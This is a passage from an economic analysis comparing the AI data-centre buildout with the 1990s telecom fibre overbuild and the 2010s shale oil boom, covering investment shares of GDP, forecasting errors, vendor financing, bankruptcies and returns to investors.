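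| Investment | Period | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, without rolling stock | 1870–1890 | 2.2%, average | Van Nieuwerburgh, September |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1%, average | Van Nieuwerburgh, March |
| Interstate highways | From the 1950s | Just over 1%, average | Schneider |
| Telecoms | 1996–2003 | 1.1%, average | Van Nieuwerburgh, September |
| Telecoms | 2000 | 1.2%, peak | Slok |
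| Housing | 2005 | 6.6%, peak | Slok |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 2025 | 1.4%, actual | Slok |
| Hyperscalers' capex | 2027–2029 | About 3%, forecast | Slok |
| AI buildout | 2025–2032 | 3.6%, forecast average | Van Nieuwerburgh, September |

### Why the AI figures disagree

The two forecasts in the table assume a lot of growth. The five hyperscalers spent a little over $400 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $800 billion in 2026. If we treat their capex as the whole buildout, reaching $10.3 trillion by 2032 would take another $9.1 trillion over the six years after 2026, or about $1.5 trillion a year, nearly twice the 2026 level. This is an imperfect approximation, since other companies also build data centres and some of the hyperscalers' money goes elsewhere, but most of the spending behind the 3.6 percent clearly hasn't happened yet.

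The best measure of actual spending comes from the national accounts. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that American businesses spent 2.5 percent of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses always buy some of these things, and the same categories averaged 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024, so the boom has added only about 1.2 percentage points. Furman compares the spending with its 2015–2022 trend and finds an increase of 1.3 points.

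Company accounts give a higher number because they cover spending worldwide. By Klein's count, the five hyperscalers and SpaceX were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter, about 3 percent of US GDP. The total includes data centres abroad, as well as spending that isn't for AI, which the Federal Reserve (2026) cited in July as a reason the level of hyperscaler capex is hard to interpret.

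Klein (2025) argued in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* that the US national accounts were probably missing some of the five largest builders' investment, and estimated that GDP would be about 0.4 percent higher if they included it. Epoch AI uses official figures for data-centre construction and above-trend spending on computers, but estimates spending on networking equipment itself because it is too small a part of the official communications series to pick out.

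Several totals of around $800 billion also measure different things. One is the five hyperscalers' worldwide capex for 2026. Another, from the research firm TS Lombard, is global spending on AI and data centres. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the firm assigns more than 80 percent of that spending to the United States, or about 2 percent of US GDP. Furman's $840 billion is the annual rate of US spending by all businesses on computers, communications equipment and data centres, including ordinary purchases they would have made anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also estimates about 2 percent of GDP, but bases this on $670 billion of spending by the largest American technology companies. It puts the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion.

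### Imported chips

Investment can equal 2.5 percent of GDP without contributing that much to it, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $40,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $40,000 to investment and subtract $40,000 for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP.

Furman assumes that imports supply 75 percent of the extra AI investment, so about one point of the 1.3 points of GDP in additional spending goes abroad. The import share is close to 90 percent for computers and about 10 percent for construction. He ran the extra spending through the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy and found that it had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The gain roughly doubles, to 0.6 percent, when he includes the rise in AI companies' share prices, which makes shareholders wealthier and more willing to spend.

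Van Nieuwerburgh describes a far larger effect. In his March draft, he attributed essentially all US growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 to AI infrastructure, and he told Columbia Business School that without data centres "we'd basically be in a recession right now". Furman's estimate is more convincing because it subtracts imports and allows for higher interest rates, which hold back other investment such as housing. It still comes from one model, and Furman presents it that way.

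Imports also weaken Slok's comparison with housing. He warns that a boom that builds this quickly can unwind just as fast, noting that housing investment fell from 6.2 percent of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0 percent by the end of 2008. But American builders put up those houses, so nearly all the lost work was in the United States. If three-quarters of the extra data-centre spending goes on imports, a rise of 2.5 points adds only about 0.6 points of domestic production, and an equal fall would remove about the same amount. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the remaining loss.

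In Furman's model, an end to both the data-centre boom and the gains in AI shares would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. The model treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, but a real one could be worse if borrowers defaulted and lenders stopped lending to everyone else.

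## How did the telecom boom of the 1990s end with too much capacity?

In the late 1990s, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre, the glass strands that carry data as light. Many companies expected internet traffic to grow more than twelvefold a year, but it only doubled each year. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send far more data through each strand. By 2002, most of the fibre was idle, the price of some long-distance links had fallen by almost 90 percent, and dozens of telecom companies were bankrupt.

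### Many carriers on the same routes

AT&T ran most of the American phone system until 1984, when an antitrust settlement split its local business into seven regional companies, the Baby Bells, and opened long-distance calling to full competition. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended competition to local service. New carriers could lease lines from the Baby Bells, and the Baby Bells could sell long-distance calls only after opening their networks to rivals. In *The Great Telecom Implosion*, Starr (2002) writes that investors put large amounts of money into the industry after the Act, and quotes an insider who recalled that "business plans all looked alike".

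The Act led investors to expect many new carriers with traffic to send, though it didn't require anyone to lay cable between cities. The web was also becoming popular, and investors paid for networks before the traffic came. The economist Mark Doms found in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* that capital spending by publicly traded carriers rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Some of the money went abroad, and government figures for spending inside the United States are usually about a tenth lower.

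Carriers borrowed much of this money. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note on the telecom and AI booms, reports that telecom companies issued about 15 percent of new American junk bonds in 1997 and close to half by 2000. These bonds pay high interest because the borrower may well default. A co-founder of Level 3, one of the new fibre companies, recalled that it was spending about $110 million a week on its network, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025).

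The new networks mostly connected the same cities. Doms reports that Chicago, Minneapolis, Kansas City and St. Louis were each served by about five long-distance fibre companies in 1990. By the end of the boom, Chicago and Minneapolis had 20 each, Kansas City had 15 and St. Louis had 14. The number of companies with nationwide fibre networks rose from four to ten over the decade.

Each company had sensible reasons to build a lot. A network that reaches 20 cities is worth more than two separate networks that reach ten each, so companies wanted to build large ones. Each also hoped to finish first and sign up customers before the others arrived. And because digging is the expensive part of a new route, it made sense to lay many more strands than anyone needed yet while the trench was open. But 20 companies reasoned this way about Chicago, and together they built too much capacity.

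### A forecast 250 times too high

The companies' forecasts relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traces the claim to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the carrier WorldCom. UUNet's chief scientist gave the figure in 1997, and the Commerce Department repeated it in 1998 with WorldCom as its only source. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that it routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone but conceded that the figure described capacity.

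That made the evidence circular. Every cable UUNet added looked like new demand, which seemed to justify the next cable.

In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, and his colleague Kerry Coffman showed that traffic on the main American internet networks had roughly doubled each year since early 1997. They worked this out from the few networks that published statistics.

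Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles almost 11 times in three years and grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold. A carrier that planned for the first rate and got the second would have built for about 250 times the traffic it received.

Most internet companies kept their traffic secret, so Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean any growth between 70 and 150 percent a year. Even at 150 percent, traffic would have grown 16-fold in three years, less than a hundredth of the forecast.

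Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At the end of 1994, the main American internet network carried about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months through the end of 2000, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million internet users worldwide, each would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Yet James Crowe, the head of Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that the rapid doubling proved the country would soon run short of fibre.

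Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that new technology and new rules made the industry's future highly uncertain. That is a fair defence of a forecast made in 1997, but a weaker one for a forecast made in 2000, because Odlyzko and Coffman had published their first estimates in 1998.

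The World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026) compares the 1990s claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days with a 2018 OpenAI analysis, which it cites as evidence that demand for computing power was doubling every 3.4 months. The two rates are almost the same, but OpenAI measured the computing used in the largest AI training runs, not how much customers were buying. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that companies building AI capacity today have overestimated demand, as the telecom industry did.

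### More light through the same glass

The carriers also misjudged supply. Before 1996, each strand of fibre carried a single beam of light. Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many beams of different colours through one strand at once, and equipment at the far end separates them. A 1996 system could send eight beams, each carrying 2.5 gigabits per second, for a total of 20. The best systems of 2000 sent 160 beams and carried 400 gigabits per second in total. A carrier could now multiply the capacity of an old cable by replacing the equipment at its ends, without digging anything up.

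American fibre routes also grew, from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000, according to Doms. The total length of fibre strands grew faster, because newer cables held more strands. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance strands grew fivefold and the amount each strand could carry grew a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

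His hundredfold figure may be too high, since the best systems in Doms's account improved only twentyfold between 1996 and 2000. With a twentyfold improvement, potential capacity would still have grown a hundredfold, or 25 times as much as demand.

Demand grew fourfold in four years, even though the internet doubled every year and so grew 16-fold. This is because the internet used only a tenth of long-distance capacity in 1997. Phone calls and companies' private data lines used the rest, and they grew much more slowly. The table applies the growth rates that Odlyzko and Coffman estimated in 1998 and sets total use at the end of 1997 to 100.

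| Type of traffic | Use, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Use, end of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Phone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Odlyzko says the carriers' mistakes were to assume an impossible growth rate for the internet and then apply it to the whole network. If all traffic had doubled every 100 days for those four years, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, and a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small, so the building made sense to people who believed the forecast.

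### What the 2.7 percent counts

Dreazen reported in September 2002, citing the research firm TeleGeography, that the country was using only 2.7 percent of its installed fibre. Engineers call a strand of fibre "lit" when it has equipment sending light through it, and "dark" when it has none. The 2.7 percent may not be the share of strands that were lit, because other estimates of that share were much higher. The investment bank Merrill Lynch put it at 35 percent, according to *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002), and the consulting firm TeleChoice put it at 20 percent, according to Channel Futures (2001).

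A lit strand can also carry far less than its capacity. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* cites an analyst's estimate that carriers used only 10 percent of the available colours on their lit strands. If 20 to 35 percent of strands were lit and each used a tenth of its colours, the country was using 2 to 3.5 percent of what its fibre could carry. TeleGeography's 2.7 percent is in the middle of that range, so it probably measures the share of potential capacity in use, not the share of strands lit. Dreazen doesn't explain how the firm calculated it.

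Low use was also partly normal. Networks need enough capacity for their busiest moments, and Merrill Lynch found that average use had historically been about 15 percent of active capacity, compared with an estimated 10.7 percent in 2002. A cable with a working life of 25 years should also be fairly empty when it's new.

Companies that sold fibre used these points to argue that there was no glut. The manufacturer OFS assumed that peak data traffic was ten times the average, multiplied the 10.7 percent average by ten, and predicted a shortage by the winter of 2002. Merrill Lynch thought peaks were only five or six times the average, which would leave more than a third of active capacity free at peak times. TeleChoice had found that 63 percent of routes between major cities were "at or near capacity", according to eWeek's *Study*. If TeleChoice counted only equipment already in place, its finding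 is compatible with 80 percent of the fibre being dark, because a carrier on a full route could light another strand.

### Prices and debts

Prices are better evidence of a glut than any of these percentages, because carriers short of capacity don't keep cutting prices. In early 2000, a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year to lease. About two years later it cost $200,000, according to Light Reading, which also reported an average fall of 70 percent on long-distance routes. Dreazen gives a steeper average fall of 65 percent a year for two years, or 88 percent in total.

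Prices could fall that far because a network costs a great deal to build and very little to use. Once the cable is in the ground, a carrier with spare capacity is better off selling a link cheaply than not selling it. The carriers all sold much the same thing, so customers chose the lowest price.

A carrier that leased out ten of those Los Angeles links in 2000 took in $18 million a year. Suppose its business then doubled each year, as internet traffic did. Two years later it would lease out 40 links, but at $200,000 each they would bring in only $8 million a year. Its revenue would have fallen by more than half, and it would still owe the same interest on its bonds. The telecom industry had both kinds of overbuilding, since much of its fibre was idle and the fibre in use earned poor returns.

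Bankruptcy didn't remove the excess capacity. Dreazen warned that carriers leaving bankruptcy without their old debts could charge even less than before and drive their surviving rivals out of business.

Odlyzko finds that the industry's total revenue was still growing during the crash, helped by mobile phones, and that the long-distance carriers' losses came mainly from voice calls. But capital spending by the publicly traded carriers collapsed from $121 billion in 2000 to $49 billion in 2002, almost back to its level at the start of the boom.

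### Loans from the equipment makers

The carriers' suppliers had lent them some of the money. This was vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to or invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. Commentators now compare the practice with the chipmaker Nvidia's investments in its customers.

Suppose an oven maker lends a bakery $400,000 to buy its ovens. The oven maker reports a $400,000 sale, although no money has come in from outside. If the bakery fails, the oven maker loses most of the loan and a future customer, and its new ovens have to compete with the bakery's used ones.

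Tunguz's *Circular Financing* (2025) puts the customer financing commitments of Lucent, the largest American maker of telecom equipment, at $8.1 billion. Its Canadian rival Nortel had committed $3.1 billion, of which customers owed $1.4 billion, and Cisco had promised $2.4 billion. Other counts differ, partly because the commitments changed from month to month. eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires* reported in 2001 that Lucent had committed $5.7 billion in 2000, and that Nortel's commitments had dropped from $4.1 billion to $2.8 billion in three months.

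Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to businesses. In October 1998, Lucent agreed to lend it up to $2 billion, according to CFO magazine. Tunguz writes that Winstar went bankrupt after Lucent refused it a final $90 million, and that Lucent wrote off $700 million. Nortel had extended $150 million in credit to another small carrier, NETtel. When NETtel failed, the highest bid for everything it owned was $21.4 million.

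Lucent set aside $3.5 billion for bad loans to customers in 2001 and 2002, but the loss of orders hurt it far more. Its revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800, according to Lazonick and March in *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*.

Vendor financing made the boom and the bust worse, but it wasn't the main source of money. *The Capex Cycle* puts the industry's vendor financing commitments at perhaps $25 billion to $33 billion in late 2000. The industry's total debt was about $1 trillion.

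### Fraud at WorldCom

WorldCom made its profits look larger by recording everyday running costs as capital spending. Suppose a bakery buys $100,000 of flour and records it as an oven that will last five years. The accounts now include an oven that doesn't exist, and only $20,000 of the cost counts against this year's profit. The bakery therefore reports $80,000 more profit than it earned, even though it has spent the full $100,000.

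According to *The Capex Cycle*, WorldCom moved more than $3.8 billion of costs in this way and overstated its assets by more than $11 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with $41 billion of debt, then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

Other companies inflated their revenue with swaps, in which two carriers with spare capacity sold each other the right to use part of their networks. In Starr's example, each records $150 million of revenue, and the industry looks $300 million larger although neither company has gained a customer. Equipment makers inflated their revenue too. The SEC, the American financial regulator, charged Lucent with a $1.1 billion accounting fraud that included a $125 million software sale to Winstar.

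Accounting fraud hid the excess capacity from investors for a while but didn't create it. Starr dates the false accounting to around 2000, when executives were realising there wasn't enough business for everyone. Companies had already dug the trenches by then, and honest carriers with the same debts failed too.

### Who lost, and how much

Starr counted 23 telecom bankruptcies by September 2002. Other counts are higher because they include smaller companies or cover more years. Communications of the ACM gives more than 60, and Tunguz gives 47 from 2000 to 2003 among the new local carriers alone.

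Shareholders in American telecom companies lost about $2 trillion. Noam (2006) puts the worldwide loss at $4 trillion. These sums are several times what the carriers spent on their networks, because share prices had risen far above the cost of the assets. Much of the loss therefore consisted of paper gains from a year or two earlier. Lenders, however, had supplied cash, and Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that investors would have to write off much of the industry's $1 trillion debt.

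The damage spread to the rest of the economy mainly through investment. Business spending on computers, software and communications equipment had added about three-quarters of a percentage point a year to American growth from 1998 to 2000. In 2001, it subtracted 0.4 points. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the cut in technology spending in 2001 and nearly all of the cut in 2002. Half a million people in the industry lost their jobs. These effects were large for an industry whose services made up only 2.2 percent of GDP in 2003 (Pociask 2004, *A Failure to Communicate*).

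### Who bought the fibre

Some of the buyers were other carriers. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of Global Crossing, a price that valued all of its shares at about $400 million. Global Crossing had listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The Indian carrier VSNL bought an undersea cable network from Tyco for $130 million, less than a tenth of what Tyco had spent on it.

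Level 3 survived, although its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value. In 2002 a group led by Warren Buffett invested $500 million in the company, which used the money to start buying weaker rivals. In 2011 it bought Global Crossing for about $3 billion, including debt.

IEEE ComSoc reports that much of the fibre laid during the boom sat unused for more than a decade, until video streaming and other services absorbed most of the excess in the early 2010s. Some remained unused even then. Communications of the ACM noted that carriers had laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the 2000s and that nobody knew how much of the old fibre was still unused.

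A rough calculation gives a similar date. If the country was using 2.7 percent of its fibre in 2002, traffic had to grow 37-fold to fill it. That would take about five years if traffic doubled annually. But Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at WorldCom, expected growth to slow to as little as 40 percent in 2003, and at that rate it would take almost 11 years. The calculation is only a guide, because better equipment kept raising the limit and carriers needed spare capacity well before they reached it.

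A wait that long can ruin an investor who has borrowed. A carrier that owes $100 million at 10 percent interest and earns nothing for ten years ends up owing $259 million. Demand for fibre did eventually come, but too late for the people who had paid for the cables.

### Did society come out ahead?

Investors lost money in the boom, but customers got cheap internet capacity, and people often defend the boom on those grounds. An article from the Richmond Fed called long-distance capacity "a buyer's market". But when a carrier sells a $1.8 million link for $200,000, most of the customer's gain is the carrier's loss. Society as a whole gains only if cheap capacity leads people to do valuable things they otherwise wouldn't have done.

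Some evidence suggests that adding capacity did not make traffic grow faster, at least at first. Odlyzko studied the link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss university network, which had detailed records. SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998 and increased it almost fivefold between the summer and the end of 2000. Traffic kept growing at about 88 percent a year, apart from a brief spurt after the first upgrade. Cheap long-distance fibre also did little for people with slow connections at home. In 2002, about 80 percent of American households could get broadband, but only 10 percent subscribed.

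Capacity would have become cheap even without the glut. If new equipment let each strand carry at least 20 times as much, and demand grew fourfold by 2001, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could in principle have carried all the 2001 traffic. Some older fibre worked badly with the new equipment, and some routes would have filled up, but carriers could have added cable on those routes when they needed it, as they had before the boom.

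The waste was much smaller than the losses on the stock market. The consultant Mark Bruneau found that carriers spent at least $70 billion more from 1997 to 2002 than the growth in traffic justified, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*. That is about 0.7 percent of one year's GDP at the time. Cheap fibre may have made up for the waste by making online video viable a few years sooner, but no one has shown that it did. Bruneau's figure also excludes other harm from the bust, such as lost jobs and a collapse in telecom research.

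Only part of what the carriers bought lasted long enough for later users. Doms cites a 1998 government survey in which the communications industry put 72 percent of its capital spending into information-processing equipment, mostly communications gear, computers and software. That category may include some cable, but much of it was electronics that went out of date long before traffic filled the fibre. The lasting part of the network made up less than half of the cost, as it does in an AI data centre.

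## Why did the shale oil boom lose money when its oil was sold?

American shale companies lost money even though they sold their oil, unlike telecom companies, which lost money on fibre that hardly anyone used. From 2010 to 2020, shale companies spent about $300 billion more than they took in, and the oil they added helped push oil prices below what many of their wells needed to break even. Two investors, Jeff Currie and Harris Kupperman, think AI data centres could also have plenty of customers but poor returns.

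### Wells that fade within a year

Shale is a dense rock that holds oil too tightly for it to flow into an ordinary well. In the 2000s, American companies learned to get it out by combining two techniques. In horizontal drilling, a crew drills down to the shale layer and then turns sideways to follow it, often for a mile or more. In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, the crew pumps in water and sand at high pressure. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so the oil can flow out.

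Oil flows fastest from a shale well at the start, when the pressure is highest. *Continued investment is needed to maintain or grow Permian production*, published by API, the American oil industry's main lobby group, reports that a typical new well near Midland, Texas, produces about 730 barrels a day in its first full month and only about 200 by the end of its first year. JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, reports that output falls by more than 50 percent in the first year and another 30 percent in the second. Companies had assumed that the decline would slow to between 5 and 10 percent a year after about five years, but JPT found that output from older wells was falling faster than that.

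A shale company therefore has to keep drilling just to maintain its output. In *Rapid declines from horizontal wells require more drilling to sustain production* (2025), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) found that US wells outside Alaska and Hawaii that produced 11 million barrels a day in December 2023 produced only 6.7 million a year later, a fall of 39 percent. Companies had to start more than 15,000 new wells in 2024 to make up the difference.

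Suppose a company produces 7,500 barrels a day and its existing wells lose 40 percent of their output each year. To keep production steady, it has to replace 3,000 barrels a day. If each new well adds 300 barrels a day by the end of the year, the company needs ten wells, which cost $80 million at $8 million each. The table shows what it can afford at two oil prices after paying royalties, taxes and running costs.

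| | Oil at $90 | Oil at $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash kept per barrel | $60 | $25 |
| Cash for the year | $164 million | $68 million |
| Cost of keeping output level | $80 million | $80 million |
| Left over, before interest | $84 million | –$12 million |

At $90 a barrel, the company could keep its output steady and pay its owners $84 million. Instead it drills 25 wells for $200 million, borrowing the $36 million it lacks, and raises its output to 12,000 barrels a day. It now has to spend $128 million a year on 16 new wells to keep output at that level. If the price then drops to $50, it takes in $110 million, which leaves it $18 million short. That is a larger shortfall than it had before it grew, and it also has to make payments on its debt.

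### Borrowing on $100 oil

The company in the example spends 122 percent of its cash flow, slightly above the 110 to 120 percent that Currie gives for the energy industry at its peak. CNN (2020) reported that low interest rates and rapid growth had made it easy for shale companies to raise money from investors. In his November 2025 research note, covered by Bloomberg (Wethe, 2025), Currie wrote that producers spent so much because they were confident that oil would stay at $100 a barrel. There was some basis for that confidence, since American crude averaged about $95 from 2011 to 2013.

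The oil also needed pipelines. According to Currie, producers kept only their drilling debt on their own balance sheets and signed long-term contracts with separate companies that paid to build the pipelines. Many of these companies were master limited partnerships, which are publicly traded and taxed favourably.

This arrangement moved the debt off producers' books, but they still had to pay. A producer that commits to pay $5 a barrel to ship 10,000 barrels a day, whether or not it has the oil, owes about $18 million a year. That bill stays the same when the oil price falls, and a lender who looks only at the producer's debts will miss it.

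Kupperman, who manages the hedge fund Praetorian Capital, phoned shale executives during the 2010s to ask them to stop drilling. *Datacenters Are the New Shale Oil…* condenses a few dozen of these calls into one invented conversation. The executive can't dispute that the wells lose money at $55 oil, but has promised shareholders growth and will drill "as long as someone will fund them". Kupperman writes that investors did want growth in the early years, and that companies later kept drilling partly because they had committed to spending and needed to reassure their banks. This is one investor's dramatized recollection, but it fits an industry that spent more than its cash flow for a decade.

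### The crashes of 2014 and 2020

American crude output rose from about 5.5 million barrels a day in 2010 to 8.8 million in 2014. In November 2014, OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that Saudi Arabia leads, chose to defend its market share instead of cutting production to support the price. Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in the summer of 2014 to below $30 by early 2016.

A company that drilled a shale well in the summer of 2014 sold much of the well's oil at the bottom of the market, because shale wells produce so much of their oil early. API says about 80 percent comes out in the first two years. That may be too high, since the declines JPT describes would leave more for later, but the early years still matter most. Suppose an $8 million well yields 200,000 barrels over its life. At $60 of cash per barrel, it brings in $12 million and earns a $4 million profit. At $25, it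 brings in $5 million and loses $3 million, even though the company has sold every barrel.

Producers cut back sharply on drilling, but output fell only slightly. According to the EIA, the number of rigs drilling in the main shale regions fell by 64 percent between October 2014 and December 2015, from 1,309 to 475. Output that December was only 8 percent below its peak. Companies had stopped drilling their worst sites first and were getting more oil from each new well. They also had no reason to shut wells they had already paid for, because those wells still brought in money even at $25 a barrel. Telecom carriers had kept selling cheap links over their fibre for the same reason.

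Oil prices partly recovered, then collapsed again in the pandemic. Poole (2020), in *Bankrupt Oil and Gas Producers Number 215 Since 2015*, reported that they fell from $63 a barrel in January to below $20 in March. One day in April, American oil traded at almost $40 below zero, because storage was filling up and traders had to pay others to take their oil.

### What investors lost

In its *Oilfield Services Bankruptcy Tracker* (2022), the law firm Haynes Boone counted just over 600 oil and gas bankruptcies in North America from 2015 to 2021, involving more than $321 billion of debt. According to *5 U.S. Oil Patch Firms See Bankruptcy Fears Turn Into Merger Mania*, 274 were oil and gas producers. Another 293 were service companies, which drill and fracture wells for the producers, and the remaining 37 mostly ran pipelines. The service companies owed $122 billion. They had to cut their prices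 when drilling slowed, which helped the producers but hurt the service companies' lenders.

These failures came in two waves. Producers that went bankrupt in 2016 owed $56.8 billion, and those that went bankrupt in 2020 owed $53 billion, according to OE Digital's *North America Oil Bankruptcies Hit Highest Q1 Level Since 2016*. The second wave included Chesapeake Energy, a fracking pioneer. The $321 billion overstates shale's share because it includes companies such as Seadrill, an offshore driller that went bankrupt for the second time in 2021.

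The consulting firm Deloitte calculated in 2020 that shale companies had spent $300 billion more than their cash flow since 2010, Argus Media reported. That alone doesn't prove a loss, but Deloitte also found that the companies had written off more than $450 billion of invested capital, accepting that they wouldn't recover it. The pandemic made the losses worse, but the industry as a whole was already losing money (Deloitte, 2020).

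Currie puts the loss of share value at $2.6 trillion, almost six times the write-offs. Shale specialists were worth far less than that in 2014, so the figure must cover much more of the oil industry. Like the $2 trillion that telecom shareholders lost, it also includes the loss of paper gains from the boom.

On the MacroVoices podcast in early 2026, Currie said that American oil producers had destroyed 54 cents of every dollar investors gave them from the 2010s to 2021, twice the rate of the 1990s. He didn't explain how he had measured this. Ending the count in 2021 makes the result look worse, because oil rose well above $100 the next year, though that came too late to help shareholders whose companies had already gone through bankruptcy.

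### Too much oil at the old price

Shale producers always found buyers for their oil, except during a few weeks in 2020. They overbuilt, which led to poor returns but left almost none of the idle capacity seen in the telecom bust. Currie told MacroVoices that engineers, rather than demand, destroyed shale by pumping about three times as much oil as anyone had expected.

America's extra 3.3 million barrels a day in 2014 was only about 3.5 percent of world consumption. Even a small surplus can cut the oil price sharply, because drivers don't travel much further when petrol gets cheaper, and most wells keep producing. Slower growth in China and OPEC's decision not to cut production also played a large part in the crash. But OPEC was reacting to shale, and in earlier gluts it had often cut production to hold the price up.

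No single company could have prevented this. A company producing 12,000 barrels a day supplies about one in every 8,000 barrels worldwide, too few for its drilling to have a visible effect on the price. Each company could reasonably take the $100 price as given when it planned its wells, but together they were adding enough oil to lower it.

The shale boom benefited fuel buyers and the United States, which became the world's largest oil producer. *The shape of the AI boom is shale* (Gladwyn, 2025) calls this a paradox of abundance, in which better technology attracted so much capital that it ruined many of the investors. Much of the money they lost went to customers through lower fuel prices.

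### How investors forced restraint

Shareholders turned away first, and by 2020 lenders had too. In Kupperman's invented conversation, the executive's company borrows at 18 percent interest and must also give its lenders the right to buy shares. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey that year, one oil executive called access to capital "our greatest risk and challenge," though he described his company as financially strong and low-cost, according to JPT. Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that the private capital available to the industry has fallen by 75 percent.

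Companies that couldn't borrow had to pay for new wells with cash from old ones. The survivors drilled less, paid more to shareholders and bought one another. In the largest deal, ExxonMobil bought the Texas producer Pioneer for about $60 billion in 2024.

American oil output recovered despite companies' restraint, reaching a record 13.8 million barrels a day in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Oil Producers Need to Step Up Drilling to Sustain Output, EIA Says* (2025). Companies had found they could make money while growing more slowly, helped by higher prices after the pandemic.

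The boom ruined many shale companies and left the lowest-cost producers with fewer rivals. Kupperman exaggerates when he writes that the companies "all went broke" or sold for pennies on the dollar. EOG Resources never went bankrupt, and Deloitte judged that between a quarter and half of shale operators would remain solvent even at the low prices of 2020.

### Computing by the hour

In February 2025, the short-seller Jim Chanos was repeating a joke that tech companies looked like frackers, as Krugman notes in *Why AI Spending Reminds Jim Chanos of the Fracking Bubble*. Currie made the argument in more detail that November. Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, much as oil companies sell oil by the barrel. Currie wrote that the industry expected the price to settle between $1 and $2 an hour, and he likened this confidence to shale producers' faith in $100 oil. He also compared the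 rush for data-centre sites with the rush for drilling land, and the separate companies that own some data centres with the pipeline partnerships.

Currie and Kupperman are both investors. Currie works with the energy teams at his employer, Carlyle, and argues that money will move out of technology and into commodities, so Carlyle could gain if he persuades people. Kupperman says he has no involvement in data centres. Their interests are a good reason to check each part of the comparison, though they don't make either man wrong.

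Hourly prices are mixed evidence for Currie's argument. By his account, an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip cost $2.42 in early 2026, down from about $3 but rising again. That was still above the range he thought companies were too confident about. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips do more work in an hour, so its rent can fall even without a glut, though its owner earns less either way. A falling oil price is a clearer sign of a glut because a barrel from 2026 is no better than one from 2022.

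Demand for computing is also growing much faster than demand for oil. Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025) cites this as a limit of the comparison. If the price of oil halves and people use 5 percent more, the industry's revenue falls by almost half. If the price of computing halves and customers use three times as much, revenue rises by 50 percent. But a data centre that is already full can't sell more, so its revenue still halves. The extra revenue goes to whoever builds the new capacity, which they have to pay for first. Fast-growing demand makes idle chips less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a return on the chips already in place.

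Computing isn't as uniform as oil, either. The infrastructure investor Stonepeak predicts in *The Adolescence of AI* that businesses will send difficult tasks to the best models at premium prices, routine ones to cheap public clouds, and confidential ones to private systems. Even if it's right, the routine market would work like a commodity market. And when customers pay extra for a better model, the company that trained the model may keep the premium while the company that owns the chips collects an ordinary rent. Google trains models and owns chips, so it could gain either way. Oracle mainly rents out capacity, so it has less protection.

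Currie also pointed out that people talk about monopoly in AI, which they never did in shale. The hundreds of shale companies had no way to limit supply together. The few hyperscalers could slow their spending if prices fell, and each is large enough to notice its own effect on the market. So far they have all raised their spending from year to year, partly because they fear losing customers to one another.

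In Currie's version of the crash, cheap Chinese AI takes the place of Saudi oil. Gladwyn, who invests in technology companies, expects China to push prices down with subsidised power, cheap state finance and free models. He also expects Western governments to keep Chinese providers away from sensitive work, which would give approved companies protection that shale producers never had. Hyperscalers can rent out the chips that free Chinese models need. Those models threaten OpenAI and Anthropic more directly because they compete with the two companies' own models. Hyperscalers would be affected if OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't pay for the capacity they have ordered.

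### Wells lose oil, chips lose value

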